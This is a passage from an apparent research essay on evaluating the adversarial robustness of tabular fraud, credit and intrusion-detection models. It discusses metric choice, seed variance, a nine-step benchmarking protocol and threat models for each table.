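Measures of ranking quality avoid this problem, but they can hide large differences at the alert levels a security team could handle. AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random malicious record above a random benign one, also covers alert levels that no team could handle. Zaro also tested his models on kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. XGBoost had a slightly higher average AUROC than the random forest, 0.966 against 0.963. But when he set both to flag 1% of benign traffic, XGBoost detected 40% of the new attacks and the forest 76%. These were new attacks,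 not altered records, but AUROC has the same limitation for both.

Scoring models only on the bad records they catch favours those that flag more records, such as the network that refused every loan. On the intensive-care data, the random forest predicted 49.3% of deaths and XGBoost 80.4%, yet the forest had the higher Matthews correlation coefficient (0.438 against 0.405), which accounts for both kinds of error. The forest predicted death much less readily, which lowered its robust accuracy even before any attack.

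Setting every model's threshold to the same false-alarm rate on clean validation data removes this difference. The attack doesn't change that rate if only fraudsters alter their records. PR-AUC is still useful as a second measure, but only for comparing models on the same dataset, because the PR-AUC of a random ranking depends on how common fraud is.

### Random seeds

Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and held out a fifth of that tenth for testing. For the card data, this leaves about ten fraudulent payments in each test set. XGBoost scored 0.774 and the network 0.651 under Square Attack, but both had standard deviations of about 0.22 over three runs, so another three runs could easily put the network first.

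Results can vary widely between random seeds, even with more data. In Zaro's tests on new attacks, the FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. Its average was 18%, below XGBoost's 21%, but a study that happened to use only the successful run could have reported that it did far better than XGBoost.

What the seeds change also matters. Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with five seeds against the same trained models, and most results varied by less than one percentage point. This shows that the attack is stable, but not that a retrained model would do equally well. Zaro's seeds changed the data split, the sample and the starting point of training, so his intervals cover more of the uncertainty.

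### A protocol that researchers could run today

The data and most of the software for a fair comparison already exist. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose tables with written rules.** The credit and phishing datasets from *TabularBench* are a good start because each has a plausible attacker. If records have dates, train on earlier ones and test on later ones.
2. **Write down the threat models before training anything.** For each one, list the columns the attacker can change, the limits in raw units, the allowed category switches and the formulas to recalculate. Include at least three sizes of budget.
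3. **Train four kinds of model.** These are ordinary trees, robust trees, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained network. A foundation model can be added with and without a defended context. Give each the same number of tuning trials, the same validation data and the same goal, and report the computing time.
4. **Set each model to the same false-alarm rate**, such as 1%, on clean validation records.
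5. **Attack only the records that someone would want to alter.** Run MOEVA, TabularBench's evolutionary search, on every model. Add a search that uses the thresholds for trees and CAPGD for networks. Then try every altered record on every other model.
6. **Count a record as broken if any valid altered version fools the model.** Check validity on the final raw record, after rounding and recalculation. Run random noise with the same limits as a control.
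7. **Double the number of search steps until the results stop falling.** For foundation models on the phishing data, robust accuracy more than halved when Djilani and colleagues raised MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds.
8. **Run an exact search or a proof on a random sample** to see how much the attacks missed. A mixed-integer program can do this for trees, and verification software can attempt it for small networks.
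9. **Repeat everything with at least five seeds** that change the split and the training. Report the difference between models within each run, along with clean and robust detection at every budget.

The computing time is manageable. Zaro's main experiment, with four models and five seeds, took 76 minutes on one rented graphics card, though it involved little tuning and no robust training. MOEVA, the exact searches and the robust trees would add much more time, so a first study might use two datasets and attack a few hundred records per run.

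### Can one threat model suit every table?

Loan applicants and botnet operators can change quite different things, so one could reasonably object that any benchmark that imposes a common threat model will be wrong for most of its users. The objection holds for a single ε applied to every column, which is why a tabular version of RobustBench can't simply copy the image leaderboard.

A benchmark can report several threat models for each table. The loan data could have separate columns for an applicant who lies on the form, an applicant who buys forged documents and a corrupt employee who can edit any field. If trees beat networks in all three, the lender doesn't need to know which attacker is most likely. If the ranking differs between columns, the lender can use the column that matches its situation. The payments in FraudBench show how much the threat model can matter, since the mask removed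 nearly all of the constrained attack's valid successes.

The results should stay in separate columns, because an average hides the effect of the strongest attacks. Silva and colleagues gave CatBoost 65 points out of 100 when they averaged over all the suitable attacks, including one that never succeeded, but 13 when they used only the strongest. Having several threat models also gives researchers more chances to pick the one that favours their method. Publishing the list of threat models before the results, and reporting every entry, makes that harder.
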